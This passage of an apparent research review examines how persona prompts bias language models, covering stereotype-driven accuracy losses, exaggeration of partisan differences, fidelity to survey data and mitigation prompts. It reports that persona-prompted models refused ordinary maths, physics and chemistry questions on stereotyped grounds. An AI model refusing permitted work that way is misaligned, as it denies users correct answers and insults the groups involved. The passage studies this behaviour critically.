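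Someone who relies on a persona would want to know whether it is protecting an identity or imitating a stereotype, because only imitation is likely to cause errors on subjects unrelated to politics.

### Personas that fail at chemistry

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence on the second and third cases. It gave models 19 identities based on disability, religion, race, gender or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics, medicine, law, ethics and programming. The four political identities were a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican, a Barack Obama supporter and a Donald Trump supporter. Most of the results come from the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

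With that model, a physically disabled persona scored on average 33 per cent lower than an able-bodied one. The drop is relative, so if the able-bodied persona had answered 60 per cent of questions correctly, the disabled persona would have answered about 40 per cent correctly. The disabled persona did worse on 23 of the 24 question sets. But when Gupta and colleagues asked the model directly who was better at mathematics, its answer was that physical disability had nothing to do with mathematical ability.

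Refusals made up 58 per cent of the disabled persona's errors. In one, the model wrote that as a physically disabled person it could not do mathematical calculations. A religious persona declined a physics question, saying that its beliefs centred on faith and morality. The Trump-supporter persona declined a question about transition metals, saying that it believed in supporting the president's policies rather than focusing on scientific knowledge.

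These errors are hard to explain as identity protection. Not knowing about transition metals wouldn't raise someone's standing among Trump supporters, and a disabled person who wanted to defend disabled people's reputation would have a reason to get the algebra right. The errors make sense if the model is reproducing an outsider's low opinion of the group. The extra text in the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the persona "a human" scored about the same as no persona, and the personas of a man, a woman and a white person showed no significant drop from that level.

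Gupta and colleagues did, however, ask for something close to imitation. One of their three prompts told the model: "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." Another told it to stay in strict accordance with the nature of the identity, and the third to stay true to the identity's characteristics. The model made an insulting assumption about a disabled person's abilities, but following these instructions would have required it to assume something about them. The wording also affected the size of the drop. The disabled persona's average drop was 53 per cent with one of the prompts and 40 per cent across all three.

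For political personas the differences were smaller and less regular. On questions about moral scenarios, the Trump supporter scored 27 per cent lower than the Obama supporter. Refusals made up less than 11 per cent of the political personas' errors, so most of their mistakes were wrong answers. When Gupta and colleagues compared the two personas only on questions that both had answered, the Trump supporter still scored 39 per cent lower on college mathematics.

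The 39 per cent figure needs caution because it comes from a single run with a single prompt on 99 college mathematics questions. If the Obama supporter had answered 36 questions correctly, a 39 per cent drop would leave the Trump supporter with 22, a difference of 14 questions on one subject out of 24. Still, the direction of the difference fits a stereotype about which party's supporters are better educated.

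The results also varied between models. Gupta and colleagues tested 12 of the identities on three others:

- The November 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo did worse than the June version, with significant drops for all 12 personas.
- Llama-2-70b-chat showed drops for every persona except the Obama supporter and the atheist, but the gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas was much smaller.
- GPT-4-Turbo showed significant differences for only five personas. Both the Trump and the Obama supporter were among them, and the Trump supporter scored about 15 per cent lower than the Obama supporter on some question sets.

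All four models are old, and the decline from June to November shows that newer versions are not always less affected.

None of these questions had an answer that suited one party, so the study cannot measure a congruence gap. It shows that a persona prompt can make a model act out a stereotype on questions where the group has nothing to defend. It does not rule out some other process when a model with a persona reads evidence about gun control. But if the model also misread that evidence in favour of the persona's party, identity protection could explain only the errors about guns. Imitation could explain those and the errors about science, if the model had learned both that Republicans oppose gun control and that people mock Trump supporters as ignorant of science.

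### How models picture the two parties

If a persona's answers come from the model's picture of a group, the accuracy of that picture matters. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared models' descriptions of the two main American parties with survey answers from the parties' supporters.

Their starting point is a theory about how stereotypes form in people. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common in that group than in others, even if most members lack it:

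representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

For example, about 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 per cent of people worldwide, so its representativeness is more than 5. People therefore tend to overestimate how many Irish people have red hair. On this theory, stereotypes often exaggerate a real difference between groups.

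To measure exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale and had also said where they thought each party stood. On health insurance, for example, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. The researchers put the question about the parties to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. They then calculated a number, γ, from this equation:

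predicted Republican position = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

γ is the amount by which a prediction overshoots, divided by the real gap between the parties, so an accurate prediction has a γ of zero. On health insurance, Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1, a gap of 1.8. GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9, which is 2 points too high and gives a γ of 1.11. Survey respondents placed the party at 5.13, which gives a γ of 0.13.

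Averaged over the ten questions, γ was 0.44 for people and ranged across the models from 0.59 for Llama-3-8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. These averages are unstable because γ becomes very large when the parties barely differ. On women's rights, the real gap between the parties was about a quarter of a point, and people's γ was 3.26. Without that question, people's average falls to 0.13 and GPT-4's rises from about 0.9 to 1.0.

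The distance between the parties is easier to interpret. The table shows it in scale points, calculated from the averages Jeoung and colleagues published.

| Question | Real gap | Gap people perceived | Gap according to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 1.80 | 2.25 | 4.60 |
| Women's rights | 0.27 | 0.79 | 2.60 |
| Defence spending | 1.01 | 1.49 | 2.60 |
| Government aid to Black Americans | 1.29 | 1.33 | 4.88 |
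| Abortion (four-point scale) | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Average of all ten questions | 1.07 | 1.52 | 3.41 |

People thought the parties were about 1.4 times as far apart as their supporters really were. GPT-3.5 put them at more than three times the real distance, and Llama-2-70B at about twice. But GPT-3.5 exaggerated less than people did on abortion, and Llama-2-70B gave both parties the same position on the rights of people accused of crimes.

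Some of this may not be exaggeration. The question asks about the party, whose leaders and platform can be further from the centre than its average supporter. People answered the same question, so comparing models with people is fairer than comparing either with the supporters' own views. But the survey data combine decades of interviews, with more than 22,000 Democrats answering one of the questions. If the parties have moved apart, a model that describes them as they are now will seem to exaggerate compared with an average over those decades. This problem also affects the comparison with people, because those interviewed in the 1980s were describing the parties of the 1980s.

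Jeoung and colleagues also report that certain prompts, such as one that explained how stereotypes form, sharply reduced another score, κ. This is the representativeness of the model's most distinctive answer divided by the share of real supporters who gave that answer. The researchers added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so the score depends on how many times they ran the model. Suppose a model places Republicans at 6 on the scale from liberal to conservative in all 20 runs and never places Democrats there. The representativeness of that answer is then 21 to 1. About 37 per cent of real Republicans chose 6, so κ is about 57, close to the 56.65 published for GPT-4. With only five runs, the same behaviour would give a ratio of 6 to 1 and a κ of about 16.2, close to the 16.18 published for GPT-4 with the explanatory prompt. We would expect these figures if GPT-4 had given the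 same answer under both prompts and the researchers had run the second one fewer times, so the drop in κ is poor evidence that the prompt reduced stereotyping.

The study asked models where a party stands, not how a member would answer, so it used no personas and supports the imitation account indirectly. Several models had an exaggerated picture of the parties, which they could imitate if given a persona. In Chuang and colleagues' study, models given one-line personas reversed the real partisan gap on military spending, and they may have been drawing on such a picture.

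### People who give their party's answer without believing it

The contrast between sincere people and imitating models is less clear than it looks, because people also give their party's answer when they don't believe it. In 1988, a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had gone up or down under Ronald Reagan. It had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats. Political scientists have often taken such results to mean that partisans disagree about basic facts.

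Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested another explanation, that many partisans treat a factual question as a chance to support their side. In 2004 they asked 618 Americans five questions about the economy, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, and offered a randomly chosen group $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 they asked 1,511 people a similar set. One third could earn $2 per correct answer, and another third read a message saying the questions had right and wrong answers and asking them to be as accurate as possible. The remaining third received neither. A time limit on each question made the answers harder to look up.

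Both the money and the message significantly reduced the differences between the parties. Neither gave people any information about the economy, so the people who changed their answers must already have been able to give less partisan ones. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, reached a similar conclusion from two experiments in which they paid people for correct answers and for admitting that they did not know. Small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

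An incentive could work in two ways. Some people may know the correct figure but give a more flattering one until they have a reason to be honest. Others may not know it and use an easy rule, such as "the other party is in power, so unemployment must be high", until they have a reason to think harder. Prior and colleagues allow for both. Bullock and colleagues paid people for "don't know" answers and found that they often recognise that they lack the knowledge to answer, which suggests that guessing is an important part of the explanation.

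A partisan who knows the right figure but gives the wrong one is playing a part, as a persona might be, though she has her own reason, such as the pleasure of supporting her side. This is not identity-protective cognition in Kahan's sense, because her wish to support her party changes what she reports but not what she believes. Some of the human partisan gap that researchers use as a standard for models may therefore also come from people playing a part, at least on questions about economic facts.

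### Offering a persona money

A researcher could add the same offer to a persona prompt, but it would not work in the same way. Two dollars give a person a new motive without changing what she knows. The model will never receive or spend the money, so the offer is just more text that affects which word it predicts next. Chuang and colleagues already told their personas that accurate answers would earn more, but every persona received the offer, so we cannot tell what effect it had.

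Take again the invented model that correctly gives the unemployment rate as 4.9 per cent without a persona and answers 7 per cent as a Republican. Suppose it answers 5 per cent when the prompt says the Republican will earn $2 for a correct answer. This would show that the persona had not stopped the model from using what it had learned about unemployment. It would not show that the model had believed 4.9 per cent all along and hidden it, because the model may have learned that people answer more carefully for money and be imitating a Republican who does so. Or the words "correct answer" may have weakened the effect of the word "Republican".

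A researcher could separate these possibilities by offering the persona money for the answer most other Republicans would give. If the estimate then rose to 9 per cent, the model would probably be following whatever the prompt rewarded. The researcher could also mention a payment that does not depend on the answer, to check whether mentioning money is enough to change the estimate.

A result where the offer made no difference would be equally hard to interpret. If a gap remains when people are offered payment, it probably reflects a sincere belief. In a model, it could mean that the model can't retrieve the figure, that the persona instruction affects its answer more than the offer does, or that it predicts such a character would not care about $2.

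Shanahan and colleagues suggest that researchers can distinguish different kinds of false statement by regenerating a reply many times. If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely. If it has learned something false, its answers will be much the same each time. If it is playing a deceptive character, its answers may also be consistent, but they should change with the context. A Republican persona that answered 7 per cent every time, while the same model without a persona answered 4.9 per cent every time, would fit this last case.

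### What written reasoning adds

A model's chain of thought sometimes states a stereotype openly. The clearest examples are the refusals that Gupta and colleagues collected, in which the model claimed that members of a named group cannot do certain things. But the personas also differed in accuracy on questions that neither declined. Gupta and colleagues say the model did not openly express its stereotypes in those answers, even though they had asked it to show its work on every question. Searching the reasoning for prejudiced remarks would have found many of the disabled persona's errors but missed most of the Trump supporter's.

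The role-play account is another reason for caution, because if the model is saying what a character would say, it also gives the reasons that character would give, and those reasons may have no influence on its answer.

Researchers can test for such influence by moving the reasoning to a different prompt. Suppose a Republican persona misreads 40 of 100 tables. The researcher copies its reasoning for those 40, removes the final answers, and gives it to the same model without the persona. If the model gets 38 of the 40 wrong, the written reasoning is enough to produce the error. If it gets only 5 wrong, the persona must have affected the final answer in a way that the written reasoning doesn't show. The researcher can also give the persona reasoning that the model wrote without one.

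Even reasoning that is enough to produce the error might be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. The researcher could check this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and asking for an answer each time. If the persona gives its party's answer before working out any proportions, and gives the same answer at every later point, the calculation probably had little effect on the answer.

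### Where a persona acts inside a model

Researchers can also look for the persona's influence in the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part called an MLP, which transforms the information at each word separately. Activations are the numbers these parts produce.

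*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) traced the effect of a single persona word through three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 16 personas were all students, such as an Asian student, a white student, a good student or a bad student, and none was political. The models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

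The persona had very little effect on average. Students with a negative description assigned the correct answer a probability 0.27 percentage points lower than those with a positive one. The researchers found no clear pattern for race and colour.

To find out where the effect arose, Poonia and Jain used a technique called activation patching, which works as follows:

1. They chose a pair of personas and selected the questions that one answered correctly and the other answered wrongly.
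2. They ran the model with the persona that answered correctly and saved its activations.
3. They ran it again with the other persona, and replaced the activations of one part of the model with the saved ones.
4. They measured how far this moved the model back toward the correct answer.

The measure compares the correct option's score with the average score of all four options:

effect = change in the correct option's score − change in the average score

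If patching a layer raises the correct option's score by 0.5 and the average by 0.2, the effect is 0.3. A large effect means that the patched part carries information about the persona that influences the answer.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the MLPs in the first few layers and the attention parts in the middle layers had consistently large effects. Replacing the first MLP's activations at the persona word alone had almost as much effect as replacing them at every word. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so they must have acted through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build a description of the persona at the persona word, which the middle layers then use when the model chooses an answer. They also found a few attention heads (subunits of the attention part) that gave unusually high weight to words for race.

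The finding about the early layers partly follows from the design, because the two prompts differed in only one word and any effect of the persona had to begin there. The middle layers are more informative, because nothing in the design determined where the model would use the information about the persona. It is still unclear how far the result applies to partisan personas. Poonia and Jain studied only questions that the two personas answered differently, and since the average effect was small, the model was probably close to undecided on many of them. When a model with a partisan persona confidently misreads a table, other parts of the model may be involved.

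A researcher who knows where a persona acts would still have to examine an intermediate step, such as the comparison between the two percentages in the handgun problem, to tell whether the persona changes how the model weighs evidence. The researcher could train a simple program on neutral tables, such as the one in the skin cream problem, to read from the model's activations which percentage the model has calculated to be higher. The researcher could then apply the program to the handgun table with a Republican persona. If the activations contained the wrong comparison, the persona would have interfered with the calculation. If they contained the right one and the model still gave the party's answer, the model would have read the table correctly and then written what it predicts a Republican would say.

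## How closely do persona results match those of real people?

Researchers who use personas in place of survey participants need the personas to reproduce people's biases as well as their opinions. They should separately check a bias's direction, its size, and whether answers vary as much within each group as people's do. Chuang and colleagues' one-line ChatGPT personas got the direction of the partisan gap wrong on factual questions. In Borah and colleagues' experiment, the size was probably wrong, because the models' bias toward like-minded sources seemed stronger than people's. Too little variation within groups is easier to overlook because it doesn't affect the averages.

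Suppose five Republicans and five Democrats rate the Democratic Party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and a researcher collects the same ratings from personas.

| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real Republicans | 0, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 30 |
| Republican personas | 28, 29, 30, 31, 32 | 30 |
| Real Democrats | 40, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 70 |
| Democratic personas | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 70 |

The personas reproduce the 40-point gap exactly, but every Democratic persona rates the Democratic Party higher than every Republican persona does. Among the real people, one Republican rates it higher than three of the five Democrats do. Someone who saw only the personas would conclude that a person's party almost completely determines their rating.

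Two common measures detect this problem. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within the groups. In this example, the gap between averages is the same for the people and the personas, but d is about 1.5 for the people and 25 for the personas.

The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions of answers. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, picture each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. For two equally long lists of ratings, we can sort each list, pair the ratings in order and average the absolute differences. For the Republicans above, the differences are 28, 19, 10, 9 and 48, so the distance is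 22.8 points even though the averages are identical.

### Long backstories and partisan misperceptions

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* uses both measures. The researchers chose questions on which real partisans misjudge each other, to test whether a persona answers as a party member would or as outsiders imagine a member would.

To create the personas, they had base models answer up to ten open-ended interview questions about a life story, a neighbourhood, political views and so on. The model saw its earlier answers each time, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted them. With all ten questions, the backstories averaged about 2,100 words. The researchers then matched each survey respondent to a backstory with a similar age, education, party and other traits, and compared the answers on three surveys:

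- In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 1,886 Democrats and 1,551 Republicans compared each party's members with other Americans on honesty, intelligence and three other traits. The hostility gap is the difference between the ratings a party gets from its own side and from the other side.
- Braley and colleagues asked 1,536 partisans whether they would support undemocratic acts, such as closing polling stations in towns that favour the other party, and whether most of their opponents would. People overestimated their opponents' willingness.
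- Moore-Berg and colleagues asked 1,053 partisans how warmly they felt towards each party and how warmly they thought the other side felt. People exaggerated how extreme the other side's feelings were.

The table shows the study's reported hostility gap for Democrats. The last column divides that gap by d to give the spread of answers within the groups. The first four kinds of persona used the base model Mixtral-8x22B.

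| Who answered | Hostility gap | Cohen's d | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Profile as questions and answers | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Profile beginning "You are" | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Short backstory | 0.71 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| Interview backstory | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Interview backstory with expert notes, GPT-4o | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

The shorter personas produced a hostility gap in the right direction but less than half the size of the human one. The interview backstories produced about three quarters of the human gap with Mixtral, but only 43 to 62 per cent with the other four base models.

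The method in the last row, Generative Agent, had almost the same gap as the interview personas on Mixtral, but its effect size was 64 per cent larger than people's because its answers varied less than half as much. GPT-4o received the same long interviews as the other method, so a lack of detail can't explain the low variation. It also received notes that a model had written in the role of a political scientist, and was prompted to reason about each option and predict the participant's answer. Asking for a prediction is a plausible cause of the low variation. If 60 of 100 similar people would call Democrats "somewhat more moral" than other Americans, a model that predicts the most likely answer for each person will choose it 100 times. But GPT-4o is also a chat model, and the researchers argue that chat models' training makes their answers more uniform.

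Shorter personas sometimes overstated the gap or reversed it. On the third survey, Qwen2.5-72B with a question-and-answer profile gave a gap of 4.50 for simulated Republicans, compared with 1.18 for real ones. Llama-3.1-70B reversed the gap with every short profile, so its simulated partisans predicted that their opponents would be friendlier than they were. The interview backstories corrected the direction.

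The study reports that its method reduced the Wasserstein distance from people's answers by up to 87 per cent, although the largest reduction in its three main tables is 81 per cent. The 81 per cent reduction is from 0.163 with the question-and-answer profile to 0.031 with the interview backstories. The short backstory scored 0.058. Across five base models and three surveys, the interview backstories had the lowest distance in all 15 comparisons for Democrats but in only 10 of 15 for Republicans. Longer backstories therefore usually help, but they don't guarantee a close match.

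### Newer models still exaggerate party differences

Chat models given personas have tended to exaggerate the differences between the parties. In 2023, political scientists gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 people who had taken the American National Election Studies survey in 2016 or 2020, and asked it to rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The overall averages were close to those of the real respondents, but the ratings varied too little within each party, and partisan personas' ratings of political groups were often 10 to 20 points too extreme. For example, Democratic personas rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reuses data from this experiment as an example of known failures.

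These errors matter if a researcher uses personas to decide how many people to survey. Suppose the researcher wants to detect whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. The required sample depends on the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the expected change. Among real people, the standard deviation was 31.4 and the change was 7.8 points, compared with 16.1 and 12.5 among the personas. The researcher would need about 300 people for a 99 per cent chance of detecting the real change, but would calculate from the personas' figures that 33 were enough.

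Tests on 2026 models confirm the problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models short profiles of real respondents that included party and ideology. The table shows the models' results as multiples of the human figure, so 1 would be a perfect match. Qwen and Gemma each answered three surveys, and GPT answered one.

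| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread within a party | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row shows that a persona's view on one issue, such as climate policy, predicts its view on another, such as veterans' health care, much better than a real person's does. Political scientists have long found that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold consistently partisan views. Nearly all the personas answered like politically engaged people. GPT-6.1-Sol differed most from real people on every measure, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one prompt, which may have made its answers more consistent.

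Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the same exaggeration in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. In their American data, politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

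These results seem to conflict with *Deep Binding*, where personas understated hostility, but the experiments used different questions and models. Most of the personas in that study ran on base models, while the personas that exaggerated party differences ran mainly on models trained to follow instructions. The direction of the error may depend on that training, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

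### Variety that comes from random answers

Researchers can make personas' answers more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less probable words more often. They can also give the personas backstories or tell the model that real people hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these changes bring the correlations between issues closer to those of real people, but largely because each persona answers more randomly.

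A group of personas can show a realistic split of opinion even when few of its members have a stable opinion. For example, half may support stricter bank regulation today and half next week, although many have switched sides in between. To detect this, Bang and colleagues compared repeated answers from each persona with those of people who took a survey twice, ten days apart. With the usual remedies, Qwen's answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as people's. A researcher using them to study how opinions change would see about twice as much change as really occurs.

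*Deep Binding* compares distributions of answers, and that comparison can't distinguish stable differences between personas from random ones. Bang and colleagues tested the short backstories that *Deep Binding* used for comparison, but not the long interviews. Surveying the interview personas again would show whether their opinions are more stable than those of the short-backstory personas.

Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of values and lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues. It then adjusts the answers to match published survey totals for each party. Among methods with the same level of consistency, it came closest to the correlations in people's answers on all three surveys with both open models. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two human samples, and it only partly improved GPT-6.1-Sol's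 results.

### Personalities and the spread of reasoning errors

Nighojkar and colleagues tested whether personas reproduce the variety in how people reason, which opinion surveys don't show. They used 45 new problems, many designed to mislead. Some contained fallacies, and others described a suspect who merely seemed likely to be guilty. People chose one of six answers, from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". They answered once under time pressure, with a riddle to distract them, and again with up to two minutes to think. The researchers collected 30 answers to each problem under each condition.

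They then asked several models the same questions, both by repeating a plain prompt ten times and by using ten personality prompts. One personality prompt described the model as anxious and emotionally sensitive, and another as calm and confident. With six possible answers, the mix of personalities matched the human distribution at least as well as the plain prompt did. This advantage did not hold when the researchers reduced the choice to three answers. The models were also poor at predicting how much people would disagree about each problem.

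In one version, the researchers weighted the personalities to fit people's answers to some of the problems, then tested the mix on the rest. This helped slightly, but it required human data from the same kind of task. The study also compared the combined results of ten personalities with those of people in general, so it doesn't show that the anxious persona reasons like an anxious person. None of the personas had a political identity.

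### When personas can replace survey participants

The evidence best supports using personas before a human study rather than in place of one. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues for using simulations to complement human data, including in pilot studies. A persona may reveal that a question is ambiguous or lacks an answer option, and a researcher can confirm the problem by rereading the question.

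Estimates of overall opinion are riskier. González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared simulated answers with a Chilean survey and found accuracy above 90 per cent on questions about trust. Results varied widely between questions, so a good match on one is weak evidence of a good match on another. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that even small, unrepresentative human samples often give more accurate results than models do.

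Personas are a poor substitute for real people when a researcher wants to compare parties, relate one opinion to another or predict what an individual will say. Chen and colleagues tested individual predictions by comparing the models with a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. The models did no better than the table on American attitudes, and they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on a survey of values in 63 countries.

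The human data needed to check a simulation depend on its purpose. Published totals are enough to check an average. To check the gap between parties and the spread within each one, researchers need the full distribution of answers for each party. To check correlations, they need the same people's answers to several questions, and to check stability, they need those people to answer the same questions more than once. A model update can change the results, so researchers should repeat the check after each one. When the political scientists reran one of their 2023 prompts after an update to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ratings were noticeably less extreme.

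Comparing personas with people on motivated reasoning requires human answers to the same problems, sorted by party and by which side the correct answer suits. In Stagnaro and colleagues' replication, the human congruence gap (how much more often people answer correctly when the correct answer suits their party) was about 9 points, so party made no difference to most people's answers. If a model's Republican personas all respond alike, they may all misread an unwelcome table, for a gap of 100 points, or all read it correctly, for a gap of zero. The average over many tables could still be 9 points. The personas would then match the size of the human bias but not the differences between people who read the same table.

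## What reduces the effect of an assigned identity on judgment?

Whether a persona should affect a model's judgment depends on the use. A fact-checking tool should reach the same verdict whatever character it plays, while a simulated voter should make the mistakes that real voters make. Researchers trying to reduce the effect have mostly wanted accuracy. Borah and colleagues tested three remedies on their groups of partisan personas that judged news claims, and two of those remedies on the agents that chose whom to consult about a puzzle.

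### Mixed groups, reminders and a second identity

- **Mixed groups:** Two Democrats and two Republicans discussed each claim, with the same prompts as before. The idea comes from the contact hypothesis, a theory that contact between groups reduces prejudice.
- **Accuracy reminder:** After giving its first answer, each agent judged the claim again. The prompt said that its task was to be accurate, and added: "Avoid letting your political affiliation influence your judgment." In the puzzle experiment, the prompt told the agent to pick the source with the better chance of being correct.
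- **Global citizen:** The system prompt listed 20 statements about openness to other people's politics, such as being able to empathise with people whatever their political beliefs. It told the agent that it had strongly agreed with all of them.

Mixed groups change the information an agent receives. All four agents are copies of one model, so the other party's personas can't add facts that the agent lacks, only points that its own party label makes it unlikely to raise. The reminder changes the stated goal. The global-citizen prompt changes the identity, but in the news experiment the party identity remained, because later prompts still called the agents Democrats or Republicans.

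The table shows the percentage of claims that groups judged correctly after discussion, averaged over both collections of claims. All figures except those for mixed groups are also averaged over the Democratic and Republican groups.

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 59 | 41 | 40 |
| Mixed groups | 63 | 54 | 49 |
| Accuracy reminder | 65 | 48 | 49 |
| Global citizen | 67 | 56 | 50 |

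Every remedy helped every model, and the global-citizen prompt helped most. But even with that prompt, Qwen did no better than guessing. Party loyalty alone can't explain Llama's and Qwen's low initial scores, so the remedies may partly have fixed some other problem. We also can't tell how much of the performance lost to the persona they restored, because the models weren't tested without one.

The results for choosing sources were less consistent. This table shows how often agents consulted a like-minded source that guessed when they could have consulted an accurate source with opposing politics.

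| | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.8% | 88.6% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy reminder | 66.5% | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| Global citizen | 67.9% | 91.2% | 95.3% |

The reminder had a large effect only on Qwen. It could not identify the accurate source, and the agents may have seen too few answers to work that out. The global-citizen prompt made Llama and Qwen choose like-minded sources more often, although it described someone eager to learn from political opponents. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) similarly reports that giving models personality traits such as agreeableness and honesty did not reliably reduce their bias.

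### What the 37 and 11 per cent measure

Borah and colleagues write that their best remedies reduced the spread of misinformation by up to 37 per cent and improved learning by 11 per cent. They don't show either calculation, but their published results suggest where the numbers come from.

The 37 per cent matches Llama's relative gain in accuracy with the global-citizen prompt. Its accuracy rose from 41.1 to 56.3 per cent, a gain of 15 percentage points, or 37 per cent of the starting figure, but its errors fell by only 26 per cent. The relative gains in accuracy were 27 per cent for Qwen and 13 per cent for GPT-3.5.

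The 11 per cent refers to the accuracy reminder in the puzzle experiment. Averaged over the three models, agents chose the like-minded guesser 81.1 per cent of the time without the reminder and 73.0 per cent with it. The 8-point drop is 10 per cent of the 81.1 and 11 per cent of the 73.0, and most of it comes from Qwen. The drop measures a change in which source the agents consulted, not whether they became better at the puzzle.

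### Does a reminder correct the reasoning or remove the character?

A reminder to be accurate could make a model with a Republican persona read the evidence more carefully, or it could make the model stop answering as a Republican. Borah and colleagues' wording encourages the second outcome, because they told the agent to set its party aside as well as to be accurate.

After the reminder, Democratic groups still ended 3 to 6 points more accurate than Republican groups in all three models, so party still affected the final answers. In Qwen, the Democratic lead was 6 points with the reminder and less than 1 point without it. However, the prompt for the last round named the agent's party again, which may have restored a character that the reminder had removed. The answers that agents gave immediately after the reminder would be a better test of its effect.

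Researchers could also test the two instructions separately, with one prompt that asks only for accuracy and another that only tells the agent to ignore its party. They should include a third prompt that asks the agent to judge the claim again, because a second attempt might improve accuracy by itself. After each prompt, they could ask which party's health policy the agent prefers, to check whether an agent that judges claims more accurately still favors its party's policy and so has stayed in character.

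### Instructions against stereotyping

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues tested 12 prompts on the June version of gpt-3.5-turbo to try to reduce the accuracy losses of the physically disabled and religious personas. They did not test the prompts on political personas. They compared the disabled persona with an able-bodied one, and the religious persona with an atheist one, on four sets of questions each. For some of the prompts, the table shows how much lower the disabled and religious personas scored than their comparison personas, as a relative drop averaged across the four sets.

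| Addition to the persona prompt | Disabled | Religious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Do your best within the confines of the role | 51% | 71% |
| Don't let stereotypes influence you | 33% | 44% |
| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25% | 59% |
| The persona is an expert in the subject | 50% | 20% |
| The persona has a relevant profession | 6% | 1% |

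Gupta and colleagues conclude that general instructions had little or no effect. Their figures suggest that the effects were inconsistent, since an instruction that nearly halved the drop for one persona could increase it for the other. Telling the model to do its best within the role increased the drop for both, perhaps because it repeated that the role had limits.

Only adding a profession that matched the subject worked consistently. For example, the model played "a physically disabled historian" on history questions and "a religious physicist" on physics questions. The profession contradicts the stereotype that caused the errors, but the person writing the prompt has to know the subject in advance, and ordinary conversations move between subjects. Expert personas can also have drawbacks. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that persona prompts gave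 answers more expert depth but made models follow instructions less strictly and add more unsupported details.

Other combinations of identities also reduced the effect. The persona "a physically disabled man" scored between "a man" and "a physically disabled person", and a persona that was both disabled and religious did better than either identity alone. The global-citizen prompt may have worked partly the same way, by making the party label a smaller part of the description.

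Adding a profession to a partisan persona could help show why a model misreads data. Suppose a researcher gives a model the handgun table twice, assigning it the persona of "a Republican" the first time and "a Republican statistician" the second. If the model misreads the table because it associates Republicans with poor mathematics, the statistician persona should do better whichever side the figures favour. If it has learned the pattern that Kahan and colleagues reported, in which skilled partisans are more biased, the statistician persona should have the larger congruence gap.

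### Answering before the persona is applied

A researcher can let the model answer without a persona first, instead of correcting the persona. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested this on nine open-weight models and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They gave each model its first answer and told it to refine that answer while adopting a persona. They expected the first answer to act as an anchor.

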